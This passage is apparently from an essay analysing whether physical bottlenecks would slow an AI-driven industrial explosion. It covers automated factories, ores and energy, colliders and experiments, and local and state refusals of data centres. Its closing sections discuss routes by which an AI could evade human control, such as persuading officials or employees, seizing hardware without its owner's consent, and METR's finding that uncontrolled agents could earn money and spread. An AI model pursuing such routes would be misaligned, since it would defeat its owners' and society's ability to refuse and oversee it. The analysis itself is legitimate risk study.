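- A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers by working around the clock. A server that costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces more than a hundred.
- Production methods stay as they were in 2017, and an industry with twice the equipment and materials produces twice as much.
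- The economy does not import or export anything.
- New equipment takes an average of one month to become useful and new buildings take six.
- The economy already has the mix of industries that allows the fastest growth.

The last assumption would require machinery to rise from 1.1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimated that overall production would take several years to double once AI could do all human cognitive work. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and then two more to double again. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Competition with humans would therefore be strongest at the beginning, when the new industry still depended on the old one.

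Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Factories without people need no offices or payroll departments, and in a fast-growing economy it makes little sense to build machines that last thirty years. Old methods could also become useful again. A 1947 steel mill might have employed fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but it needed less machinery per ton of steel, which is an advantage when robot labour is cheap. Binder estimates that changes like these would bring the doubling time to four to eight months, before allowing for consumption.

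Someone who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but barely addresses how likely it is. That is fair, because the calculation estimates how fast a fully automated industry could grow but assumes that full automation has been achieved.

### Parts that no automated plant makes

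No industry today can make all its own parts without people, and even a few missing parts could stop growth from compounding. Suppose every robot needs a set of chips that only human-run factories can make, and they make ten million sets a year. The number of robots can then grow by only ten million a year, however good the robots are at everything else. If there are ten million robots at the start, the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four.

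Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips might be the main obstacle because fabs take so long to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so even much more expensive chips would not slow it greatly. In his model, with plants running day and night, the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years if both robots and the compute to replace workers cost ten times as much. Long construction times also have a limited effect, since industry can build in parallel. If buildings took about four years to build and equipment about one, the economy would still double in roughly a year and a half.

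Those are good answers to the worry about cost and delay, but they don't show that robots could make the machines that make chips. The tables average many products within each industry, and because the model leaves out trade, it treats a lithography machine from the Netherlands much like any other machine that an American company could build. Binder acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry. One commenter suggested that older chips, which don't need the most advanced lithography, would be much easier to mass-produce.

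Binder also considered the possibility that some tasks will always need people. If one task in twenty does, workers freed from the other nineteen can move to that one, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of people. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years, during which AI might learn the remaining task. But the shortage will come much sooner if the last tasks need rare skills, because a laid-off driver cannot immediately do the work of an engineer who adjusts lithography machines.

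### Robots today

Binder accepts that current AI is not close to doing all human cognitive work. Robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and language models can direct robot arms and fly drones. These jobs are much easier than maintaining a steelworks or fitting out a chip factory.

Binder argues that robot bodies are already good enough and that the main thing missing is a mind to control them. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build underwater and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded using a prosthesis with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

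The examples show that fairly simple machines can do skilled work under good control. They are less informative about speed because, as Binder notes, remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. Slow robots would not invalidate his estimate, however. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed would replace one worker instead of four, which is like making robots four times as expensive, and the model can accommodate that. Robots that often broke things or could not do some essential jobs at all would be a far bigger problem.

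Price is unlikely to be the main problem either. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly wants to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. However, robots at these prices may not be capable of helping to build more robots.

### Ore, oil and power

In response to worries about raw materials, Binder argues that even a large rise in mining costs would do little to slow growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much equipment per ton, his estimate of the annual growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77.

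Copper is the metal of most concern. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy ten times today's size would have to use ore with about 0.15%, which would take 3.3 times as much mining equipment per ton of copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, although the wires have to be thicker. Iron is plentiful enough for tenfold growth without much extra effort.

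Rare materials are harder to assess. Strong magnets that work at high temperatures need dysprosium, which comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Magnets without rare earths are far weaker. A commenter calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

These estimates also stop at a tenfold expansion, which is about 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years for an economy that doubles every year. They support Binder's claim that ore supplies would not prevent an industrial explosion from starting, but they do not show that the explosion could continue for decades.

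Energy has a larger effect. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and there isn't enough left to build an economy five times as large. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. If all the energy came from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, Binder's growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45, and the economy would double in about 1.5 years. With nuclear power, it would double in about 1.4 years. When a commenter objected that four hours of storage is far too little, Binder agreed, so the solar figure is too optimistic for current technology.

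The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is about how much faster energy production could grow with better technology. Today's solar panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers design them to last decades outdoors. Binder, with help from an AI model, designed a thin plastic film that would last one year and weigh about 100 grams per square metre. The film, batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line could together produce the energy used to make them in about ten days. With factories and delays included, the whole system could double in about 16 days.

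Nobody has built this system. It needs a kind of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make on a large scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery materials for only hundreds of hours. Building about 100,000 GW of it would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. Binder presents the 16 days as a limit for energy alone. He thinks chips, robots and vehicles could be slower to multiply because they need longer supply chains. He has no comparable estimate for them.

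### Flies, rats and tiny factories

Forethought used biology to estimate the fastest that robots might ever double in an industrial explosion, and settled on days or weeks. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to organise the building of complicated machines. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days. Rats are stronger and more intelligent, and in good conditions they double in about six weeks.

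Flies and rats show that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly. But they eat food that other organisms have made, so they skip most of the work of turning air, water and minerals into living matter. A robot industry would have to start from ore and sunlight. Algae are a closer match because they make their own food, and the fastest double every couple of hours. But Binder points out that algae cannot generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances.

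Small machine shops may be a middle way between ordinary factories and molecular ones. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a normal-sized machine shop able to copy itself would double in about a year. Many industrial processes run five times as fast if the machines are five times smaller, and with this and some other changes, the commenter estimated a doubling time of about five weeks. The small shops could later build full-sized ones. The commenter noted exceptions to the speedup, such as ovens and electric motors.

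Molecular factories would offer an AI the most independence. In *Total Nano Domination*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that for a machine that builds from atoms, "the environment contains an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts". If the machine could also build solar cells, it could supply its own energy. This would answer Kruel's point that an AI without nanotechnology has to rely on a whole civilisation.

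A commenter replied to Yudkowsky that one cannot join just any atoms and get something useful. To use atoms as identical spare parts, a machine would have to sort them, break their existing bonds and put them where the design requires, and each step takes energy and equipment. Binder adds that nanotechnology would still face the same physical limits on the materials it used to store and transmit power, so a system that stored and transmitted power would take weeks to double. He could not rule out a doubling time of several days if the system used all its power locally.

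Hanson wrote in 2001 that manufacturing equipment made up about 5% of the economy, and manufacturing as a whole about 15%. He objected that control over atoms would directly make only the equipment cheap. To replace the rest of manufacturing, a factory would also have to handle quality control, waste and its own errors without human help, which he thought required far better AI than existed then. A superintelligence might be capable enough, but it would still have to develop the first molecular factory using ordinary laboratories and tools.

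### Does it take the whole economy?

Hanson argued more broadly that people who imagine the future tend to overestimate how self-sufficient small groups can be. Modern economies are rich because each place specialises and buys what it needs from others. In the past, small isolated regions grew more slowly than large connected ones. Hanson therefore doubted that one group, or one self-improving program, could suddenly outgrow everyone else.

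In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the writer Magnus Vinding argued that hardware production and energy would soon hold back AI progress, even if a million times as many agents were working on software. We would then be "returned to the task of advancing our entire economy", which people and machines are already working on. He also argued that many machines and power sources already run at 15–40% of their maximum possible efficiency, so engineers can double that efficiency only once or twice more.

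The point about efficiency has many exceptions. A commenter on Vinding's *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* noted that heat pumps could in theory be several times more efficient, and that crushing rock is only about 1% efficient. Also, industry in Binder's model grows mainly by building more of the same machines, rather than by becoming more efficient.

Vinding also points out that computers have greatly increased the world's ability to process information, yet economic growth has slowed slightly. Binder's explanation is that more machines were of limited use without more workers to run them. On this view, decades of partial automation are weak evidence of what would happen if machines could do all the work. Economists' models give some support to both men. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a very preliminary paper, treats every task as essential,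 which creates the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise growth dramatically. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people would still have to do any essential tasks.

Binder's calculation also incorporates Vinding's premise by including every industry that a growing economy needs, yet it still gives a doubling time of about a year. Growth can therefore be fast even if it requires the whole economy, but that requirement makes it harder for one AI to grow alone, which was Hanson's main point. As Vinding notes, both Hanson and Drexler expect AI to bring explosive growth spread across many systems and industries. Forethought similarly expects growth through the full industrial chain to distribute power more widely than a software explosion would, and to involve countries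 with a strong industrial base, such as China.

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought growth would be limited by what people want to buy, and asked who would need a new car every other day. Another compared the AI's industry to automated factories on an alien planet, where growth does not depend on whether the local animals want the products. The first reader pointed out that the comparison assumes people have lost control. The reply was that people in control might still want endless growth, such as for an arms race. Demand could therefore limit the growth of a company-run AI's industry unless its owners had an aim like that.

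Even if fast growth needed a whole economy, it could also become concentrated in one country. Binder notes that if economies doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival. A country is much larger than the small groups Hanson had in mind, and it already has mines, power stations and machine makers. An AI in a single data centre has none of these, so it would have to get its first robots and machine tools from existing industry, where it would compete with every other investor in automation for scarce machine tools.

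## Supercolliders and other large experiments

Even with plenty of chips and machine tools, an AI might need facts about nature that nobody has discovered yet. Discovering some of them may require very expensive instruments. The usual example is a supercollider, a very large machine that smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light so that physicists can study what comes out. Kruel gave particle accelerators as an example when he argued that an AI would have to rely on a whole civilisation.

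### Kelly and "thinkism"

The writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". In 2008 he wrote on his blog, The Technium, that thinkism doesn't work, so his readers need not worry about a singularity in their lifetimes. He developed the point in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, also on The Technium. He argued that no intelligence could work out how cells age by reading all the literature and thinking about it, because researchers haven't yet collected the right data. Experiments give contradictory results, which call for more experiments, and many of these take months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He also used particle physics as an example, writing that even if the smartest physicists were 1,000 times smarter, "without a Collider, they will know nothing new".

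Kelly accepted that simulations would help researchers pick out the most promising ideas, but an AI could not run all its experiments in simulation. A simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and someone has to check against reality that the missing part doesn't matter. Kelly thought a complete simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body itself.

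Kelly's remark about colliders is too strong. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson, a particle connected with how other particles get their mass, about fifty years before physicists found it in 2012. They arrived at a definite hypothesis by thinking, but they needed a collider to test it. Smarter physicists might also find something new in existing collision data.

His two examples are also slow for different reasons. Cells age slowly, so a study of ageing takes years unless someone finds a quicker sign of ageing to measure. A Higgs boson decays in far less than a billionth of a second, but collider experiments take years because the machines are hard to build and the interesting collisions are rare. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, expects its proposed next collider to produce 2.7 million Higgs bosons in 15 years, according to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European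 Strategy* (2026). That averages about 20 an hour. Two such machines would collect the same number in half the time, so money and industry could speed up this kind of research considerably.

### Would better computers need a collider?

An AI probably would not need a collider to improve its own hardware. Electrons in a computer chip move through roughly one volt, which gives them about one electronvolt of energy. CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons at almost 14 trillion electronvolts. Measuring the Higgs boson more precisely would not change transistor design. Chip designers struggle mostly with manufacturing and with known physics that is hard to calculate. Forethought's rough estimate that chip technology could improve a millionfold also relies on known physics.

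Femtotechnology, which means engineering at the scale of atomic nuclei, might be an exception in the distant future. Loosemore and Goertzel call it outlandish but say that current physics does not rule it out. Computing with nuclear matter might well require new experiments in nuclear or particle physics, but an AI would have little reason to try this before it had used up the easier improvements.

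People who build colliders develop useful technology along the way. CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, told the *Financial Times* that the next one could lead to advances in high-temperature superconductors, which have uses in energy and medicine. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026), he also pointed to the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee created in 1989 while working at CERN. But these benefits come from building and running a laboratory rather than from discoveries about particles, so an AI could pursue better superconductors by studying them directly.

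In this debate, the collider is mainly an example of an expensive experiment that thought can't replace. A chip factory would be more relevant. A new cutting-edge factory costs at least as much as CERN's next collider, and engineers need a working production line to find out how many good chips a new process will yield.

### Could a better experimenter work faster?

Loosemore and Goertzel accepted that an AI would have to do experiments, for example to move itself to faster hardware, and that it might not be able to shorten some of them even with more resources. But they thought the length of an experiment often depends on who designs it. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, an AI might get the same information from clever experiments on a much smaller scale.

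Laboratories are short of good scientists. Loosemore and Goertzel's main argument was that it would be an implausible coincidence if laboratories were also running their experiments as fast as nature allows, because the two limits are unrelated. They expected that if the world had twice as many scientists, some would discover faster methods. They added that companies complain about the cost of research staff but not about the slowness of nature.

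This is a good reason to think that experiments could go faster, but we can't infer from it how much faster. Suppose thinking takes up 60% of a research project and experiments take up 40%. If an AI eliminates the thinking time and halves the experiment time, the project goes five times as fast. To make it go a thousand times as fast, the AI would have to cut the experiments to one four-hundredth of their present length. Loosemore and Goertzel suggested that an AI with a thousand times human intelligence might produce a thousand years of science in one year, assuming that the speed of physical experiments does not become a significant factor.

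Particle physics also doesn't fit their picture of laboratories that mainly lack scientists. CERN was shorter of money than of people when it built the LHC. Canelli (2026) recalls in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* that CERN had to shed roughly 800 permanent staff to absorb the cost.

A clever experimenter could sometimes do without a collider by studying cosmic rays, which occasionally hit the atmosphere with more energy than any machine on Earth can supply. Physicists have learned a good deal from them. But the most energetic ones are very rare and nobody can choose where they land, so they are a poor substitute for millions of controlled collisions.

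### How much could an AI learn from little data?

In Read the Sequences' *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would need far less data than people do. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second, above an Earth where the average IQ is 140. After about seven weeks, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which encode a picture. Another picture arrives ten years later, and then another. Because people have a decade to study each one, they need only a few to work out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

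The senders live so slowly that they hardly notice how much time people have had to think. People eventually persuade one of the senders to mix some chemicals, which assemble into tiny machines that can build other machines. The plan takes three of the senders' days and half a billion years on Earth. A superintelligence dealing with us would be in the position of the people in the story. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps as a less likely hypothesis than Newton's.

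He granted that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it, but thought people wrongly assume that human performance is close to this limit. Each bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. In the ideal case, 20 bits would be enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones, and a single webcam picture contains millions of bits.

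A computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *could a superintelligence deduce*, objected that most of those bits have nothing to do with the question. Bayes' rule for comparing two theories shows why this matters:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same fall for an apple, so the ratio is almost exactly 1 and the odds stay where they were, however many frames the AI watches and however much compute it has. Yudkowsky accepted the principle, noting that a bit gives no information about something it isn't correlated with. He could still be right that an AI would think of general relativity, but the apple would give it no reason to prefer that theory.

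The physicist argued that even Newton's theory is out of reach. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times harder. In ten seconds, their attraction would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre. The post gives a smaller distance because of an arithmetic error. On a webcam, two apples fall side by side. To a viewer who didn't know there was a planet below them, this would look like evidence that objects do not attract each other.

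Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects more than two centuries ago, but he needed a very heavy ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. To test general relativity, astronomers used telescope records of Mercury's orbit and special photographs of a solar eclipse. The post's pictures of an apple and some grass could not replace such measurements, because they were computer graphics made with software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor general relativity.

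A commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested that quantum field theory, the standard theory of particles, more or less requires weak gravity to behave as Einstein described. An AI that already knew quantum field theory might therefore favour general relativity from the start. The reply was that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write and is much easier to compute.

A real AI could read all of published physics instead of starting from a webcam, and titotal agreed that it would reach conclusions much faster than people did from the same information. It might also get more out of the LHC's existing data. The random error in a measurement shrinks with the square root of the number of collisions, so analysis that made each recorded collision as informative as four would halve the error. But some particles may be too heavy for the LHC to make, and better analysis could reveal these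 only through any slight effects they have on other particles.

### What AI already does in particle physics

Physicists already use AI to process much of their data. The LHC's detectors produce far more data than anyone could store, and machine-learning programs help choose which collisions to keep. Other programs identify the particles in a collision or replace slow simulations of the detectors. Physicists have to check these simulations against real measurements, as Kelly would expect. AI can also help engineers design detectors and adjust the beams.

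Nobody has yet shown that AI can greatly shorten the physical work. People and machines still have to dig the tunnel, make thousands of magnets and install them. After that, physicists have to wait for enough collisions.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

Approval does not guarantee that a collider will be finished. In the early 1990s the United States was building the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas. It would have been 83 kilometres around and collided particles at about three times the LHC's energy. Its projected cost rose from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, and Congress cancelled it in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion.

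Fourteen months later, CERN's member states approved the LHC. They also had doubts about the cost, and the collider did not begin operating until 2009, but they kept paying for it. The United States eventually contributed about half a billion dollars. Canelli, a particle physicist, thinks the difference between the two projects was "not the physics but the willingness to see the project through".

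### The Future Circular Collider in late 2026

CERN wants to build the Future Circular Collider (FCC) beneath France and Switzerland, in a tunnel 90.7 kilometres around, compared with 27 kilometres for the LHC's. The first stage, FCC-ee, would collide electrons with their antiparticles, positrons, to measure the Higgs boson and other known particles precisely. CERN estimates that it would cost 15 billion Swiss francs over about 12 years, including the tunnel and four detectors. A later stage would use the same tunnel to collide protons at much higher energies. According to Scientific American, this stage would cost another 18.8 billion francs and could not start before 2072.

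Nobody has approved either stage. On 22 May 2026 CERN's governing council chose FCC-ee as its preferred next big project and asked CERN's managers to work out a "financially feasible funding plan" (CERN, 2026). The council aims to decide by 2028. If it says yes, construction would start in the early 2030s, installation would run from 2038 to 2046 and the collider would start up in the late 2040s, according to CERN's *future circular collider*.

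The funding is far from complete. Swissinfo's *Le pari à 15 milliards du CERN dans un monde incertain* reported in May 2026 that about half the money should come from member states' contributions. Physics World had earlier reported a share of at least two thirds. Thomson hoped that the European Union would commit €3 billion in 2027, and private donors had pledged €860 million, but CERN was still 4 billion francs short. Germany, its largest contributor, supported the collider in principle but objected to using the EU's budget for it. In late October Thomson was still asking European governments for support, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026).

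China had planned a rival collider about 100 kilometres around, but Swissinfo reports that it has quietly put the project on hold and postponed the decision to 2030. Loosemore and Goertzel expected rivalry to make governments spend heavily on AI, but rivalry has so far not produced a race to build the next collider.

### Money, consent and construction time

Money would be a minor problem for the largest technology companies. FCC-ee would cost about $19 billion, according to Feresin (2026) in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan capital spending of about $2 billion a day in 2026, mostly for AI, so nine or ten days of this spending would pay for the collider. If the cost doubled, as some opponents predict, it would still take less than three weeks.

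Electricity would not be a great obstacle either. The FCC would use between 1.1 and 1.8 terawatt-hours a year, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Le mystère de la matière sera-t-il révélé grâce au futur collisionneur circulaire*. The computing equipment at Colossus 2 would use more than four times as much if it ran at full power all year.

The difficulty is persuading someone to pay for a collider. Investors fund data centres because they expect to earn the money back, but a collider has no customers, so CERN has to ask governments and donors for money. A company that owned a superintelligent AI could afford to build a collider but would want to know what the results were worth.

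Building a collider also requires consent, which money might only partly secure. CERN's 25 member states have to agree, and the council has said it will take account of public consultations in France and Switzerland. Lyon Capitale's *Haute-Savoie : fin du débat public sur le futur collisionneur du CERN* reports that more than 2,400 people took part in the French-led public debate that ended on 1 October. Lyon Capitale's *Haute Savoie : 80 élus exigent plus de transparence sur le méga-collisionneur* reports that 80 local politicians, worried about lorries and excavated rock, demanded more transparency in September, when CERN had not yet carried out the environmental impact studies.

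Swissinfo's *Geneva campaigners demand local say on Future Circular Collider* describes a proposal to require a public vote in Geneva on CERN's major projects. The campaigners need 5,696 signatures and expect to submit them in February 2027. The vote would be advisory and might come too late to affect CERN's decision. Still, CERN can't move the collider as easily as a company can move a planned data centre to another town, because it has planned the tunnel around its existing site and the local geology.

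Even with money and consent, the collider would take years to build, though probably fewer than CERN has planned. Most of the money is supposed to come from CERN's annual budget, which limits how much it can spend each year, and the LHC will keep running until 2041. A builder with all the money in advance could do more of the work at once. At 15 metres a day, one boring machine would need more than 16 years to dig the ring. Sixteen machines, two starting in opposite directions from each of the eight planned surface sites, could dig it in about a year once the access shafts were ready.

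The rest of the work is harder to estimate. The collider can't circulate a beam until every section of its ring is finished, so the slowest part determines when it can start. xAI built its first data centre so fast partly because it bought finished processors. But many of the collider's parts would be custom-made, and their makers might have to expand before they could deliver faster. An AI with its own self-replicating industry could perhaps make the parts itself, but it would still need a site for the tunnel.

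## Owners, governments and rivals who can refuse

Colliders and data centres both need land. The owner may refuse to sell at any price, and if the owner agrees, a council, a power company or a government can still say no. Offering more money makes refusal less likely but doesn't rule it out, so refusal could hold back even an AI that could outbid everyone else.

### What owners and officials control

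The law doesn't currently treat an AI as a person, so an AI can't own chips or sign a contract in its own name. A person or company has to do these things for it, and can later sell the chips or switch them off. If an AI took over hardware without permission, the original owner would still legally own it and could ask the authorities to help get it back.

A new data centre usually also needs planning permission, environmental permits and a connection to the grid. Even a connected site can lose its supply. A Texas law of June 2025, SB 6, sets rules for customers that use 75 megawatts or more. According to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026), when the grid cannot supply every customer, grid companies must cut back large users that connected after 2025, unless their work is critical. The law is meant to keep the grid stable, not to control AI,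 but it means data centre owners can rely less on the grid for electricity. A site with its own turbines is less exposed to these cuts.

Governments can also block exports that both the seller and the buyer want. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium, which gave the states that secured it the power to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They want governments to keep reliable track of high-end chips by monitoring shipments, checking inventories and using chips that can report their location. They mainly have terrorists and small hostile states in mind, but the same checks would make it harder for an AI to buy thousands of chips through a front company.

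### Local opposition to data centres

Most refusals so far have come from people who live near a proposed data centre. They worry about electricity bills, water and noise rather than superintelligence. In an August 2026 poll, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). A year earlier, opinion was about evenly split.

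Two research groups count the affected projects. Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations, and its 2025 figures appear in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Data Center Watch also counts delays. Its first-quarter figures are in its *Q1 2026* (2026), and its second-quarter figures are in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Fortune (2026) has a similar count for 2025.

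| Period | Projects | Planned size | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 25 | 4.7 GW | Cancelled | Gizmodo |
| 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled | Fortune |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed | Tom's Hardware |
| January–September 2026 | Not given | At least $260 billion | Cancelled | Random Lengths News |

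The last figure is probably too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Developers cancelled about half of the $260 billion in the three months to the end of September, so cancellations were accelerating.

These sums equal about a third of the industry's spending in a year, but that ratio overstates how much opponents have stopped. Developers spread the cost of a project over several years, and they propose far more than they build. Data centres account for about 90% of the 474 gigawatts waiting to connect to the main Texas grid. Their share is about four times the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF expects all American data centres to need in 2035. Many of the cancelled projects might have failed anyway, and companies may build others elsewhere.

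A refusal matters less if the company can build elsewhere. About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. If a company tried five such sites and the outcomes were independent, the chance of losing all five would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. Each attempt would still take time and money. A statewide ban is much more effective because it can block all five sites at once.

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large new data centres in July 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order stops the state from issuing permits for them for up to a year, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026). CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers* says these sites are typically 50 megawatts or larger and that the ban will end once officials have written new standards. New York had not attracted the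 largest data centres, so it gave up less than Texas or Virginia would have. Maine's legislature had passed a similar measure earlier in the year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town struggling after its mill closed.

Voters were harder to win over. On 3 November, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) identifies Harwood, North Dakota, as the one exception. It also cites an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Even if that ratio is exaggerated, the spending clearly did not win these votes.

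Some of the measures last only 180 days, and others apply only above a threshold such as 25 megawatts. But even a 25-megawatt cap amounts to a ban on the data centres that train the largest models, since the computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw nearly 40 times that much power. State law often protects projects that already have approval, so the measures are weaker against them. According to National Law Review, limits on new sites may also make existing ones more valuable. Refusal can therefore help companies that already have plenty of compute and make it harder for a newcomer to catch up.

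### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the main Texas grid. The queue had grown to more than five times the grid's record peak demand of 91 gigawatts. The order stopped approvals until the audit was complete, and the grid operator, ERCOT, suspended its planning study for the first batch of large projects. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) pointed out that a developer might be able to avoid the pause by generating all its own power or by building in one of about 50 counties that ERCOT's grid doesn't cover.

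In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits for data centres until ERCOT had finished its review. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that environmental groups noticed in October that some construction permits were still being approved. The regulator suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and made applicants submit physical paperwork.

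Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Later that month the regulator resumed processing environmental permits, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

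The audit was still unfinished on 3 December. By that date 95% of the projects had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six of more than 400 were willing to let it publish their individual answers. ERCOT planned to complete the audit by 10 December and present it to the state's utility commission a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

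Four months is short compared with the usual wait of about four years for an American grid connection. But Hinojosa takes office in January, and her moratorium could last much longer. The pause also shows how quickly a government can change its policy, since Abbott had previously welcomed the industry.

### Sabotage between states

A company that gets every permission it needs at home may still face a foreign government that wants to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would feel threatened by a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else.

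The threatened state could secretly disrupt a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, in the extreme case, bomb the building. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that such sabotage would be relatively easy, so a state that expects it should not make an open bid for dominance. This situation is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that states agree on how they would escalate, allow some inspection of data centres and build them far from cities.

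The paper gives two historical examples of proposals to attack a rival before it became too strong. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries got nuclear weapons. The examples are better evidence that states will consider preventive attacks than that they will carry them out, especially against a rival that can retaliate.

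Rivals also have to detect a project in time to sabotage it. A new gigawatt data centre is easy to spot in satellite images, but an AI rapidly improving its own software on existing chips would look much the same in those images as one answering customers' questions. The threat of sabotage therefore constrains building hardware more than it constrains a software-only intelligence explosion.

### When refusal fails

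A company-run AI has an owner who wants it to grow and can keep looking for ways to make that happen. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but Fortune reports that construction began a few weeks later anyway. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) says that developers are tired of losing and have begun to fight back, with some success. Other developers offer compensation. Meta has agreed to pay for 7 gigawatts of power for a site in Louisiana, and the utility claims the deal will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Some companies avoid the grid by building their own gas plants, though the pollution has led to further protests.

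Governments may also refuse less often if they fear a rival will go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think that countries with more AI chips could outcompete others economically, and that voluntary pauses by companies cannot end the race. President Trump has warned American states not to regulate AI, and technology companies argue that regulation would let China get ahead. Competition for jobs can have a similar effect within a country, as the veto in Maine suggests. But it does not always prevent refusals. Texas stopped approving connections despite an enormous queue of projects.

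An AI might also persuade people to act for it. The November votes show that a well-funded campaign can fail when people expect it to raise their bills. But an AI might need only one landowner willing to sell, or one employee willing to leave a machine running, rather than a majority of voters. Institutions can protect themselves by requiring several people to agree. If an AI had an even chance of persuading any one official, it would have only about a 6% chance of persuading four independently. The protection is weaker if the same argument works on all four, or if one of them is in charge of the others.

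### Hardware without the owner's consent

An AI outside its owner's control can't count on an owner to contest refusals. METR (2024) examined what would happen if AI agents that nobody controlled tried to earn money and spread to more machines. It found no decisive barrier to their reaching the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. METR had first expected such agents to struggle to earn enough to expand their hardware, but changed its mind after finding many areas where even fairly weak agents could make money.

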